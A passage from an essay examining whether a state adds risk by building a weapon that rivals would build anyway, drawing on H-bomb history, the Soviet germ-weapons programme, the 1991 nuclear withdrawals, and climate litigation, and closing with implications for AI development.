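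Goncharov's chronology counts against it. Soviet physicists kept working on their version of Teller's failed design until the end of 1953, more than a year after Mike. In January 1954 Sakharov and a colleague, Yakov Zel'dovich, sketched a two-stage bomb, but they planned to squeeze the fuel with hot gas and did not see that radiation could do it. They or their colleagues worked that out in March and April 1954. Holloway takes this as evidence that the designers learned nothing of interest from Mike. Goncharov took part in the programme and others cannot easily check his sources, but he is open about what it gained from spying, including an early form of the radiation idea that Fuchs passed on and nobody in Moscow understood at the time.

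American tests helped the Soviet designers by showing them that a practical method existed. The Soviet breakthrough came just after Bravo, the American test of 1 March 1954, which yielded 15 megatons. By then the Soviet teams had given up on Teller's early design and had begun to see the limits of their own Layer Cake, so they inferred by elimination that the method had to involve two stages. They might have found a two-stage design anyway, since one designer had been pressing for it since 1952. But without Bravo and the earlier Mike test, they would have had less reason to persist with an idea that most of them expected to be extremely difficult.

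### What waiting would have cost

Truman's advisers did not work out what would happen if the United States held back and the Soviet Union did not. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, did so in the 1970s in his book *The Advisors* and in a 1975 article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. In the article, York assumes that the Soviet Union ignores American restraint and tests the Layer Cake in August 1953, as it actually did. Meanwhile, the United States has followed the rest of the committee's advice and improved its atomic bombs. It has therefore already tested King, a 500-kiloton fission bomb, which it actually exploded in November 1952, and the Layer Cake only matches it.

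American scientists would have detected the Soviet test at once and seen that it involved fusion. If they had then taken as long as they did after Truman's decision, they would have tested a two-stage bomb around April 1956. York thinks they might have done so by September 1955, because they would have had faster computers, more experimental data and broader political support. In his "worst plausible" world, the Soviet Union tests its own two-stage bomb on the same date as it actually did. In the world he thinks most probable, it does so in 1957 or 1958, because Soviet designers don't have the American Mike test to spur them on or to learn from.

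| | First American two-stage test | First Soviet two-stage test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

At worst, then, the United States would have come second by about five months. York considers this gap meaningless, because going from a prototype to a large stock of weapons usually takes several years, and the United States could produce them faster. His reasons for expecting a Soviet delay need some revision, since the fallout now seems to have mattered less than he thought, but Goncharov's evidence supports his view that American tests spurred Soviet work.

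Without the American programme, even in York's worst case, nobody would have set off a multimegaton explosion before the autumn of 1955, nearly three years after Mike. Stalin died in March 1953, and York thinks Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were both more interested in arms control than their predecessors, might just possibly have agreed to stop there. He puts the chance at much less than even, but thinks it was worth a small risk.

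There are two good objections to this reconstruction. The first is that it relies on the Layer Cake test to warn the United States. If Soviet designers had skipped the Layer Cake and gone straight to a two-stage test in 1955, an American crash programme would have started only then, and the United States might have trailed by two or three years. York answers, as the committee did in 1949, that a large stock of atomic bombs would have kept the country safe in the meantime. The second objection is that a balance of power may itself prevent war. Sakharov believed this at the time and wrote in his memoirs that a Soviet superweapon was vital to the balance of power throughout the world (quoted by Drell in *Andrei Sakharov and the Nuclear Danger*). An American who reasoned the same way would not have wanted Stalin to have the weapon alone, even briefly. How much that would have mattered depends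 on whether hundreds of hydrogen bombs frighten a government much more than hundreds of atomic bombs do, and the Joint Chiefs and the committee disagreed about this.

Truman went straight from "the Russians can do it" to "we have no choice", but waiting can be safe even if a rival will build the weapon. The Soviet Union would almost certainly have built a hydrogen bomb. If York is right, the United States could still have waited safely, because it would have known about a Soviet test almost immediately, could have caught up within about three years and could have relied on its other weapons until then. Britain had no such weapons to rely on in 1940, when it feared a German bomb.

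Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks it would not have helped a president. If Truman had renounced the weapon and the Soviet Union had then appeared to pull ahead, the political damage would have been severe. The prospect of that damage largely explains Truman's decision, but the damage would have been to him and his party. It has no bearing on whether the American programme made the world more dangerous.

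### The test standstill

Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the options his advisers gave him, which were to renounce the weapon alone or to build it as fast as possible. He criticizes the advisers for leaving out a third option, proposing that neither side test one. The committee had said that nobody could be confident in a Super without exploding it, and the United States had just detected a Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory. A ban on thermonuclear tests would therefore have needed no inspectors, whom Stalin would never have admitted. Both sides could have continued their theoretical work, so neither would have been starting from nothing if the other broke the agreement.

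Fermi and Rabi had come very close to this idea, but there is no record that anyone asked them to develop it, and they did not lobby for it. Bundy found no evidence that Acheson ever studied it. Oppenheimer had warned a State Department colleague that any plan less binding than the American proposal of 1946 would cause too much dissent inside the government to be ready in time.

Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, took up the idea in 1952. He urged Acheson to postpone the Mike test, which was already scheduled, and first seek a simple agreement with the Soviet Union to conduct no more tests. At Oppenheimer's security hearing two years later, he called such an agreement "self-policing", because everyone would know at once if a country broke it. Acheson thought the project had too much technical success and political support to be stopped. Nobody asked Truman to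 delay the test to seek an agreement, and Mike went off three days before the presidential election.

Bush was probably right that a violation of a test ban would have been detectable. In September 1953, a panel that included Bethe and Fermi established from fallout alone that the Layer Cake contained enriched uranium and had produced a substantial fusion reaction. Stalin might still have stockpiled untested Layer Cakes under a ban, because Soviet designers predicted the bomb's yield fairly accurately before they tested it, and they developed a powerful fission bomb that they never tested. He would have been less likely to do this with the two-stage bomb, because its Soviet designers had serious doubts about it until they understood the role of radiation.

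The timing was also awkward, because in December 1951 the Soviet government had scheduled a test of the Layer Cake for March 1953. By late 1952, an agreement would have required Stalin to cancel that test while the Americans kept a better design that they had only promised not to test. Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have agreed, even in 1950. But asking would probably have delayed Mike by only a few months, and a refusal would have given American officials better evidence about Soviet intentions than they had when they nodded in answer to Truman's question. American officials also never tried the majority's idea of leading by example, though two later presidents tried it with other weapons.

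## Two acts of unilateral restraint, in 1969 and 1991

Two American decisions test the forecast that a rival will carry on whatever the other side does. Richard Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in November 1969, and George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons in September 1991. Neither president waited for a Soviet promise. Mikhail Gorbachev matched Bush's cuts within eight days, but after Nixon's announcement the Soviet Union secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history.

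### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since 1943, and by the late 1960s secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. Nixon's advisers still saw little military use for them, because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and are hard to control, and because the United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons entirely, though he kept chemical weapons and continued research on vaccines and other defences.

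*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that American planners feared hostile poor countries would acquire germs as a "poor man's atomic bomb". The review finds this a more plausible reason for Nixon's decision than public anger over a 1968 army test in Utah in which nerve gas killed some 3,000 sheep, since nerve gas is a chemical weapon, not a biological one. A country with a large nuclear arsenal loses if a cheap alternative spreads, so on this reading the decision could benefit the United States even if Moscow ignored it.

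Nixon also backed a British proposal for a treaty. The British draft banned research on germ weapons and provided for on-site checks, but the United States and the Soviet Union left both provisions out of the text they agreed on. Countries signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, making or keeping germ and toxin weapons, but it has no inspectors. The standstill on hydrogen bomb tests that Vannevar Bush proposed in 1952 would have needed no inspectors because such tests are obvious from abroad, whereas nobody can tell from outside whether a laboratory is working on a vaccine or a weapon.

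### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet army had worked on germ weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s the effort had stalled, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had allowed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko to suppress genetics for a generation. In 1971 Leonid Brezhnev's government secretly ordered a second programme based on genetic engineering and set up Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the whole complex came to include five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. Scientists there made plague bacteria that could resist common antibiotics. They also tried to combine bacteria with viruses, so that killing the bacterium with an antibiotic would release the virus.

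From 1975 this work violated a treaty that the Soviet Union had helped to write, and Western governments knew very little about it. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed about a dozen of the programme's former scientists for a 2012 history, call American intelligence on it in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*). In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages. Soviet officials blamed the resulting outbreak on tainted meat. After a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, Soviet leaders chose to keep hiding it, according to records published by the National Security Archive. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted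 the violation in 1992, but Russian officials have since resumed denying it.

### What Soviet officials believed

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director until he defected in 1992, gives the best-known account of how its staff saw Nixon's decision. In *Biohazard* he says that he and his colleagues did not believe the announcement and thought the Americans had hidden the work better. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found no weapons programme. Alibek joined in the mid-1970s, after the expansion had begun, so he can explain why people in the programme kept working but not why Brezhnev's government ordered the expansion.

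Other scientists remember the same message. Everyone Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had to attend briefings where the KGB said that the United States was still working on germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the usual story was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the weapons work to universities and companies. American openness could do little to counter this story. The United States destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign reporters, and in August 1972 it showed the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, former weapons buildings that it was converting to cancer research, but he complained that the visit was superficial.

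The United States also fed the suspicion. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) sets out the evidence that American intelligence deliberately misled Moscow. Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence secretly working for the Americans, was one of the channels for false reports that the United States was running a hidden germ programme despite Nixon's renunciation. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake". It may have strengthened Soviet officials' existing belief, and it gave advocates of a bigger programme something to cite.

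It is unclear how much difference the deception made. Soviet leaders intensified their germ work in January 1973, at about the time the false reports were arriving, but they had ordered the new programme in 1971. Zilinskas also thinks that the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence must have known that the American programme was over, because they saw the raw reports. They had little reason to correct the officials below them, since military intelligence regularly exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons. So some leaders probably knew the truth and went ahead anyway, while the generals and scientists they relied on did not know it.

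### Because of the restraint, or in spite of it?

The push for the new programme came mainly from two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young and politically gifted biochemist, knew how far Soviet biology had fallen behind. In 1970 or early 1971, by Pasechnik's account, he wrote to the party leadership that the country had to apply the new genetics to weapons. Former colleagues doubted that he cared about the weapons themselves. He is supposed to have said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had long directed the army's germ weapons work and wanted to save it from colleagues who thought it useless.

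Neither man's wish for a bigger programme depended on the American decision to stop, and other Soviet motives were also unrelated to it. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and many of the scientists interviewed said that the weapons were meant for China. Nixon's announcement could not make China look less dangerous. Zilinskas also quotes a report that Brezhnev told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" and would meanwhile press on with huge military programmes. Much of this account is reconstructed, since the files are closed and none of the scientists had the clearance to know how leaders decided, but it is consistent with the programme having grown in spite of American restraint.

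The restraint may still have helped the Soviet programme in two ways. Once the United States had stopped, a Soviet germ arsenal had no American counterpart, which made it more valuable. No witness gives this as a motive, though the people best placed to know have kept silent. There is better evidence that published American documents helped Soviet weapon designers. The United States declassified many documents from its old programme in the 1970s, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the design of one Soviet bomblet closely resembles an American one described in them.

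But American restraint also came close to helping. In the late 1960s the Soviet germ programme was so unproductive that, according to the Biopreparat scientist Igor Domaradskij, the military command considered closing it. Officers who thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons pointless could now cite the United States, which had just come to the same view. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov won the argument by telling them that the Americans had lied and were using genetic engineering to make new weapons. If that is right, the programme's supporters had to rely on the threat of a rival that had already stopped. An American programme that was still running would have given them a real threat to cite, as it had in August 1967, when Soviet leaders reviewed the evidence of a large American chemical and biological effort and ordered preparations to match it.

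This is therefore the best historical case so far for the claim that a rival will build regardless, because the Soviet Union expanded its programme after the Americans stopped. It is weaker evidence that an American programme would have added no risk. The danger from germ weapons comes largely from accidents, theft and the spread of knowledge, and each programme adds its own. Besides the anthrax at Sverdlovsk, an open-air test of Soviet smallpox in the Aral Sea infected a scientist on a passing ship, who carried the disease to port. Further American production and testing would not have prevented these accidents and could have caused others.

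### The withdrawals of 1991

By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, mines, depth charges and short-range missiles, for use on or near a battlefield. In August hardline Soviet officials tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, then began discussing how to use the opportunity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, published the day after Bush's speech, they worried most about the thousands of small warheads scattered across the disintegrating Soviet Union. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, adds that the American military had a low opinion of nuclear artillery anyway.

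Bush consulted hardly anyone abroad in advance, and Koch notes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that his calls to other leaders came too late for detailed discussion. On the morning of 27 September he telephoned Gorbachev, who asked whether Bush was acting "unilaterally" and asking the Soviet Union to consider its own steps. Bush said yes. Gorbachev replied that he could answer only in principle, and that the answer was positive, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991). Bush spoke on television that evening, and Gorbachev announced his own measures on 5 October. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* lists most of the pledges.

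| Weapons | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Bring home and destroy all | Destroy all |
| Nuclear mines | No pledge | Destroy all |
| Weapons on surface ships and attack submarines, and for land-based naval aircraft | Remove in normal times | Remove and put in central storage |
| Air defence warheads | No pledge | Put in central storage and destroy a portion |
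| Bombs for other tactical aircraft | Keep | Offer to store them centrally if the United States does the same |

The United States was to destroy about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads, and to take about 500 weapons off ships, submarines and naval air bases. The Soviet stock was far larger, at 15,000 to almost 22,000 tactical warheads by outside estimates. In November the CIA judged that Gorbachev's measures would destroy or store almost 75% of them and destroy more than half, according to the Center for History and New Media's *CIA briefing on Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces*. So he was offering to give up the use of several times as many weapons as Bush. The National Security Archive's account in History News Network, *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016), likewise describes Soviet measures that matched and sometimes exceeded the American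 ones. Yeltsin renewed and expanded the pledges in January 1992, and by that May all the tactical weapons stationed in the other former Soviet republics were in Russia.

Gorbachev had his own reasons to agree. The CIA thought he wanted the warheads out of the republics and, after the coup, needed to prove that he was still a credible negotiating partner. Soviet officials also calculated how much money the cuts would save. He might have withdrawn many of these weapons anyway, because troops leaving Eastern Europe had already taken a large number home. But he had been in no hurry to scrap whole classes of them before Bush called, and the timing mattered because the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months later.

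### What Russia did with its promises

Neither side allowed the other to inspect its warheads. At a meeting in Moscow on 6 October, the American negotiator, Reginald Bartholomew, said that Washington did not want to negotiate over each side's unilateral steps. He promised regular information about the destruction of American weapons and assumed that the Soviet side would do the same, according to the Soviet minutes, *Record of the Main Content of Consulations* (Berdennikov, 1991).

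The speed of the exchange depended on this informality. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, by Sokov and Potter, recommends the method because presidents can use it without their legislatures. The drawback is that nobody can settle a dispute about compliance. The CIA doubted from the start that Gorbachev could carry out everything he had promised, and expected him to ask for technical and perhaps financial help. In 1996, when NATO was preparing to expand eastward, Russian military officials proposed going back on the pledges, and the defence minister, Igor Rodionov, wrote that Russia might have to increase its tactical weapons near its borders. Since the mid-2000s American officials have said that Russia has not kept all its promises, but Russia does not publish the figures needed to check this.

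Outside analysts estimate that Russia now has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads and the United States about 200. Critics of the initiatives are right that the United States had no way to enforce Russia's pledges. But by the same estimates, more than 80% of the Soviet stock is gone. Age and lack of money would have removed some of those weapons without any pledge.

### When a rival answers restraint

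Verification does not explain why the two outcomes differed, because neither side could count the other's warheads in 1991 any more than it could search the other's laboratories in 1972. The inability to check did harm in combination with other problems. In 1969, news of American restraint reached Soviet decision-makers through agencies that gained from disbelieving it, while American agents were planting evidence that it was false. In 1991, the two presidents spoke directly, and their officials met within days to explain what they would destroy. A rival that cannot verify a pledge has to decide whether to trust the person who brings the news, so a state that wants others to believe in its restraint should at least not run deceptions that contradict it.

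The two cases differed much more in what a country could gain by cheating. A secret stock of nuclear artillery shells would have given almost no advantage to a country with thousands of long-range warheads, and after the coup such shells were mainly a danger to their owner. Genetic engineering was new in 1971, and nobody knew how much military power it might bring. Zilinskas describes Soviet thinking about engineered germs that could kill the survivors of a nuclear war. The research also had large civilian uses, which made it worth funding and easy to hide, as is true of AI.

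Both steps were safe because neither president gave up much that he valued. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons had little use, and Bush kept the Trident submarines, any one of which could have destroyed the 50 largest Soviet cities. In Parfit's terms, the United States was in the flat valley, where one can act alone and lose nothing. Stopping its germ programme did it no evident harm, even though the Soviet Union cheated for two decades. But a suspicious government can easily dismiss so small a sacrifice, which makes it poor proof of good intentions.

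The talks of 6 October show how quickly the matching stopped once it required greater sacrifices. The Soviet side proposed that both countries destroy all their naval tactical weapons and put the bombs of their tactical air forces into storage. Bartholomew said that keeping part of the naval force served stability, and that the Pentagon would receive the proposal to store bombs "without much joy". The Americans wanted both countries to scrap land-based missiles with several warheads each, which were the core of the Soviet long-range force. General Fyodor Ladygin answered that this would shift the balance in strategic warheads from parity to two to one in favour of the United States. Gorbachev also stopped nuclear tests for a year, but the United States went on testing until Congress imposed a pause in the autumn of 1992.

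What each government expected from the other depended on the political situation. In the early 1970s the Soviet General Staff thought that the United States was ahead, and Brezhnev reportedly saw détente, the easing of tension with Washington, as a breathing space in which to gain the upper hand. In October 1991 Bartholomew told Soviet officials that the danger of a surprise nuclear attack had disappeared, and they agreed that this made many nuclear questions easier. American restraint gave Gorbachev an occasion to do quickly what his own interests already favoured, but it did not cause the political change.

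A rival is likely to reciprocate restraint if it believes the other side has stopped, has little to gain from going on alone, and was building mainly because the other side was. The Soviet biological weapons programme met none of these conditions fully. Soviet leaders distrusted the announcement or had reason to let others distrust it, the new science promised a great deal, and China remained an enemy. A government needs evidence on each of these points whether it claims that its rival would ignore its restraint or hopes that its rival would copy it. If it hopes to be copied, it should also ask what it would lose if nobody followed, a question neither Nixon nor Bush had much reason to ask.

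## Climate treaties, lawsuits and the argument that others will emit anyway

Governments have long asked what they would lose by cutting emissions alone. The United States Senate raised this concern in July 1997 in a resolution, passed 95 to 0, on the treaty that governments were about to negotiate in Kyoto. Other public bodies have since defended themselves in court by arguing that others would emit anyway, and judges have had to decide whether that was true and whether it mattered.

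### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

The 1992 United Nations climate convention, which the U.S. Senate approved unanimously, called on industrialized countries to take the lead in cutting emissions. In 1995 the parties agreed that the next treaty would put no new limits on 129 developing countries, among them China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. Senators Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, objected. Their resolution, the Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), advised against signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound industrialized countries to new cuts without also binding developing countries to specific limits in the same period.

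Senators expected developing countries' emissions to pass those of the United States and other rich countries as early as 2015. They also feared that unequal obligations would cause Americans to lose jobs and trade.

American negotiators at Kyoto still accepted a target of 7% below the 1990 level, according to a speech in the Congressional Record (1998). Stuart Eizenstat, who had led the delegation, admitted that persuading developing countries to make cuts would be tough. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Warming issues* reported that Hagel told him the administration should not carry out any part of the protocol before submitting it to the Senate. President Clinton never submitted it, and in 2001 George W. Bush rejected it for reasons that closely matched the Senate's two conditions. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in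 Copenhagen* credits the resolution with stopping ratification, which is plausible because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

The senators' forecast was good. China alone overtook the United States as an emitter within about a decade. But the senators argued that going first was unfair and costly, and that leaving out most of the world was "environmentally flawed", not that American cuts would achieve nothing. In Parfit's terms, they thought they were standing on the lower peak, where the first step leads downhill.

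Their resolution did not commit the Senate to accept limits if China did. The Senate could still have refused on grounds of cost, so China had little to gain by agreeing. The European Union later made a conditional offer, promising to cut emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2020 whatever others did, and to 30% below if others made similar cuts. The Hoge Raad (2019), the Dutch supreme court, recorded in a judgment on Dutch emissions that the EU was on course for a cut of 26 to 27%, although others had not made similar cuts.

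### Rising emissions in China and India

The argument about developing countries reached the U.S. Supreme Court after Massachusetts and other states sued the Environmental Protection Agency for refusing to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency replied that its refusal contributed too little to the states' losses for a court to hear the case, especially since rising emissions in China and India would probably offset any American reduction.

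In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the agency's argument that growth in foreign emissions would offset an American cut. They answered that a cut "would slow the pace of global emissions increases, no matter what happens elsewhere". If China's emissions will rise by ten units whether or not the United States cuts one, the cut leaves the world with nine more units instead of ten. Foreign growth would offset the cut only if the cut caused it, and the agency had not separated that case from growth that would happen anyway.

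The majority also noted that American transport alone emitted more than 1.7 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide in 1999, over 6% of the world total. It added that the EPA itself supported voluntary cuts, which the agency presumably would not have done if it thought cuts made no difference.

Chief Justice John Roberts made the best case for the other side. American vehicles produced 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and new cars accounted for only a fraction of that. About 80% of emissions came from outside the country, and he argued that growth in emissions there would probably overwhelm any American reduction "many times over". To sue, Massachusetts had to show that new rules would probably save some of its coastline, and Roberts thought nobody had come close to doing so.

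This argument has some force as a reading of the rules on who may sue. But it shows at most that the benefit was small and hard to trace, not that it was zero, because a slightly smaller rise in sea level floods slightly less land.

Both sides also predicted how other countries would respond. An expert for the states predicted that other countries would adopt American clean-car technology, which Roberts dismissed as almost fanciful. The EPA suggested instead that acting alone might make it harder for the president to persuade developing countries to cut their emissions. That is a serious argument, because a state that makes a concession without getting anything in return has less to bargain with. But the agency offered it as a possibility, with no more evidence than the expert had.

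### Coal from somewhere else

A federal appeals court considered replacement in the strict sense in 2017. The Bureau of Land Management had approved four leases of public land to extend the life of two coal mines in Wyoming. The mines produced about a fifth of American coal, 230 million tons a year, and burning that much coal emits about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide. The law required the agency to compare leasing with not leasing. The agency concluded that emissions would be about the same either way, because other mines would supply the missing coal.

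In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit called this the "perfect substitution assumption" and found it unsupported and irrational. The agency had no data on whether other mines could fill the gap, or at what price. It had also written that the replacement coal would cost more, and power companies burn less coal when its price rises. In one scenario from a government forecast that the agency relied on, coal was 52% more expensive in 2030 than in the main projection, and Americans burned 16% less of it.

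The agency answered that the country's growing need for electricity would outweigh any effect of price, but the judges found no sign that it had compared the two. Like growth in China, growing demand is also irrelevant, because demand can rise overall and still be lower than it would have been with cheaper coal.

The agency also made the stronger form of the claim, that the replacement coal would do more lasting environmental damage than coal from Wyoming. George's colleague made the same argument about the zealous chemist. The agency may have been right about each ton. But if the replacement coal was also more expensive, power companies would have bought fewer tons, so the agency could not assume that the total damage would be higher.

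Wyoming's lawyers had a better argument, that the missing coal would come from neighbouring deposits at the same cost, so the price would not change and replacement could be nearly complete. The court set this argument aside because the agency had never made it. Another difficulty is that the same agency controls much of the region, and a government can hardly excuse one lease by pointing to others that it would grant itself.

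The Tenth Circuit left the leases in place, and mining had already begun on three of them. The agency only had to redo its analysis and could then lawfully have reached the same decision. According to E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal*, this was the first time an appeals court had directly addressed the theory in a coal leasing case, though two other courts had been unconvinced by similar arguments in 2003 and 2014.

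### Small shares and the waterbed

Urgenda, a Dutch foundation, sued the Netherlands to make it cut emissions by at least 25% between 1990 and 2020. By the time of the appeal, officials expected a cut of about 23%. The government accepted that climate change was dangerous and that it had to act, but it argued that Dutch emissions were tiny globally, that the extra cut would have no measurable effect on temperature, and that other Europeans would offset much of the cut by emitting more.

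The last argument relied on the EU's carbon market, which caps the total emissions of the firms it covers and lets them trade permits. If Dutch power stations need fewer permits, firms in other countries can buy the spare ones. The government's lawyers called this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

This is the strongest argument for full replacement in these lawsuits. The appeal court replied that other EU states had their own duty to cut emissions, and that nobody could assume they would do less than the Netherlands, which lagged behind Germany, Britain, Denmark, Sweden and France. That doesn't really answer the argument, because firms can buy spare permits whatever their governments intend. A better reply is that replacement can be complete only because governments have already agreed on a joint limit, which they can lower. Rules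 that the EU adopted in 2018 also cancel part of any large surplus of permits, so emissions elsewhere no longer replace some of the national cuts.

In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order to cut emissions by 25%. It gave two reasons for rejecting the arguments that the Dutch share of emissions is small and that other countries will emit anyway. First, the world can emit only so much before warming becomes dangerous, so every cut leaves more room, and "no reduction is negligible". Second, if courts accepted these arguments, any country could use them to escape its duty, and countries are more likely to act when none of them can.

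This is a more useful version of the objection "What if everyone did that?", which Glover thought weak. The Dutch judges were choosing a rule that many states and courts might follow, rather than weighing a single act, and a rule that excuses everyone makes others more likely to emit anyway.

### How much do others make up?

Carbon leakage is the share of one country's emissions cuts that is offset by increases elsewhere. It can happen because factories move to countries with looser rules, or because a country that burns less fuel lowers the world price, which encourages others to burn more. The Dutch government also warned of leakage, but the appeal court found that the government had not shown leakage would occur.

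In a 2014 meta-analysis of 25 studies, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found that estimates of carbon leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. At that average, if a group of countries cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes, world emissions fall by about 86. The average fell to 6% when the countries also charged for the carbon in their imports.

Some estimates are much higher. In 2005 Mustafa Babiker produced a model with leakage of up to 130%, which means a cut could raise global emissions, but that result depended on assuming that much heavy industry would move abroad. In 2012 Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr used actual trade data to estimate that countries with Kyoto targets had reduced emissions at home by about 7% but had not reduced the carbon in what they consumed, because they imported more of it. This is the best evidence that the senators of 1997 had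 a point, but it is uncertain because China's exports boomed in the same years for other reasons. Helena Naegele and Aleksander Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had pushed manufacturing emissions abroad, though permits had been cheap and firms had received many of them free.

Replacement is likely to be higher when a country stops selling a fuel than when it stops burning one. For a small change, the share that other sellers replace is roughly s / (s + d), where s is the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1% and d is the percentage by which buyers cut back. The coal forecast in the Wyoming case suggests that d is about 0.3, since it pairs a 52% higher price with 16% lower consumption. If s is 1, other mines would replace about 77% of the coal, and 23% would stay unburned. For the Wyoming leases, that 23% is about 88 million tons of carbon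 dioxide a year, minus the emissions from any gas that power stations burned instead.

Other sellers replace all of the lost supply only if buyers ignore the price (d is zero) or if those sellers can expand without limit at the same price. Neither is common. A government may well be right that others will make up most of the difference, but the remainder can still be large, and it is the government's own contribution.

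### Duties that do not depend on success

The Dutch Supreme Court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires states to take reasonable measures against serious dangers but not to guarantee the result. Lawyers call this a duty of conduct. A state can breach it even if the harm would have happened anyway.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, applied this idea to climate change in an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations*, such opinions do not bind states but carry great authority, and this one was unanimous. Some states had argued that nobody could prove causation when the causes were so spread out, while others wanted the court to presume it. The judges accepted neither position, as the text in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International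 Court of Justice* (2025) shows.

The International Court of Justice separated two questions that the replaceability claim treats as one. A court can find that a state broke its duty without proof that the state caused any damage. To make the state pay compensation, the court must also find a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and the damage. Other polluters do not excuse a state at either stage. Scientists can work out each country's share of past and present emissions, and an injured state may bring a claim against one polluter without suing all of them. Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025), in *ICJ*, an analysis for the website Carbon Brief, therefore stress that those harmed may be entitled to reparations.

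The judges also said the wrong lies in failing to take proper care, not in the emissions themselves. A state could commit it by granting licences to look for fossil fuels, a decision similar to the one in Wyoming. A state also cannot avoid the duty by staying out of the treaties, as the United States stayed out of Kyoto, because it would then have to show that its own policies meet the general duty to prevent serious harm to the environment.

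The same court had dealt with a much graver version of the excuse in 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia under the Genocide Convention. The judges found that Serbia had not itself committed the genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, but that it had great influence over the Bosnian Serbs who did and had not used it to try to prevent the genocide. They held that a state cannot defend itself by claiming, or even proving, that its best efforts would have failed. They noted that this is hard to prove, and that several states might have succeeded together if each had done its duty. But the court awarded Bosnia no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian efforts would have averted the killings.

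These rulings do not show that the replaceability claim is false. In the American cases judges found the forecast mistaken or unsupported, but in the Bosnian case they said it would be no defence even if it were true, which is a conclusion about blame. A government that wants to know whether its programme makes the world more dangerous still has to work out what others would do.

### Tonnes and thresholds

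The argument that no reduction is negligible depends on warming rising in step with total carbon dioxide emissions, so that each tonne adds a little harm whoever emits it. Loss of control of an AI system may not work like this. If the danger begins when anyone builds a system above a certain level of ability, a state that stops does not lower a shared total, and stopping may prevent no harm once a rival has crossed that threshold. As in the two-state example, one builder is then enough to create the whole risk, so the claim that a state adds no risk is harder to dismiss for AI than for coal.

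Climate change also has thresholds, called tipping points, beyond which the change becomes abrupt, but nobody knows exactly where they are. Suppose one is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1°C and 2°C of warming. Then every hundredth of a degree in that range adds one percentage point to the chance of crossing it, so the risk rises gradually even though the change itself is abrupt. Similarly, if nobody knows which AI system will be the dangerous one, each more capable system adds to the chance of building it. This argument is weaker if a rival is sure to build all the same systems soon.

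Climate change and AI also differ in how countries' contributions combine. If two countries emit ten units and six units, the total is sixteen, and either can reduce it by stopping. If AI becomes dangerous at a threshold of ability, the danger depends on the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence, and two models of ability ten and six do not add up to sixteen. The state with the weaker model could stop without changing the frontier. If the leader had stopped at six, the frontier would have stayed there until somebody else built a more capable model. With a threshold, the excuse that others will build it anyway is therefore much better for the state that is behind, yet the United States, which has the strongest models, also uses it.

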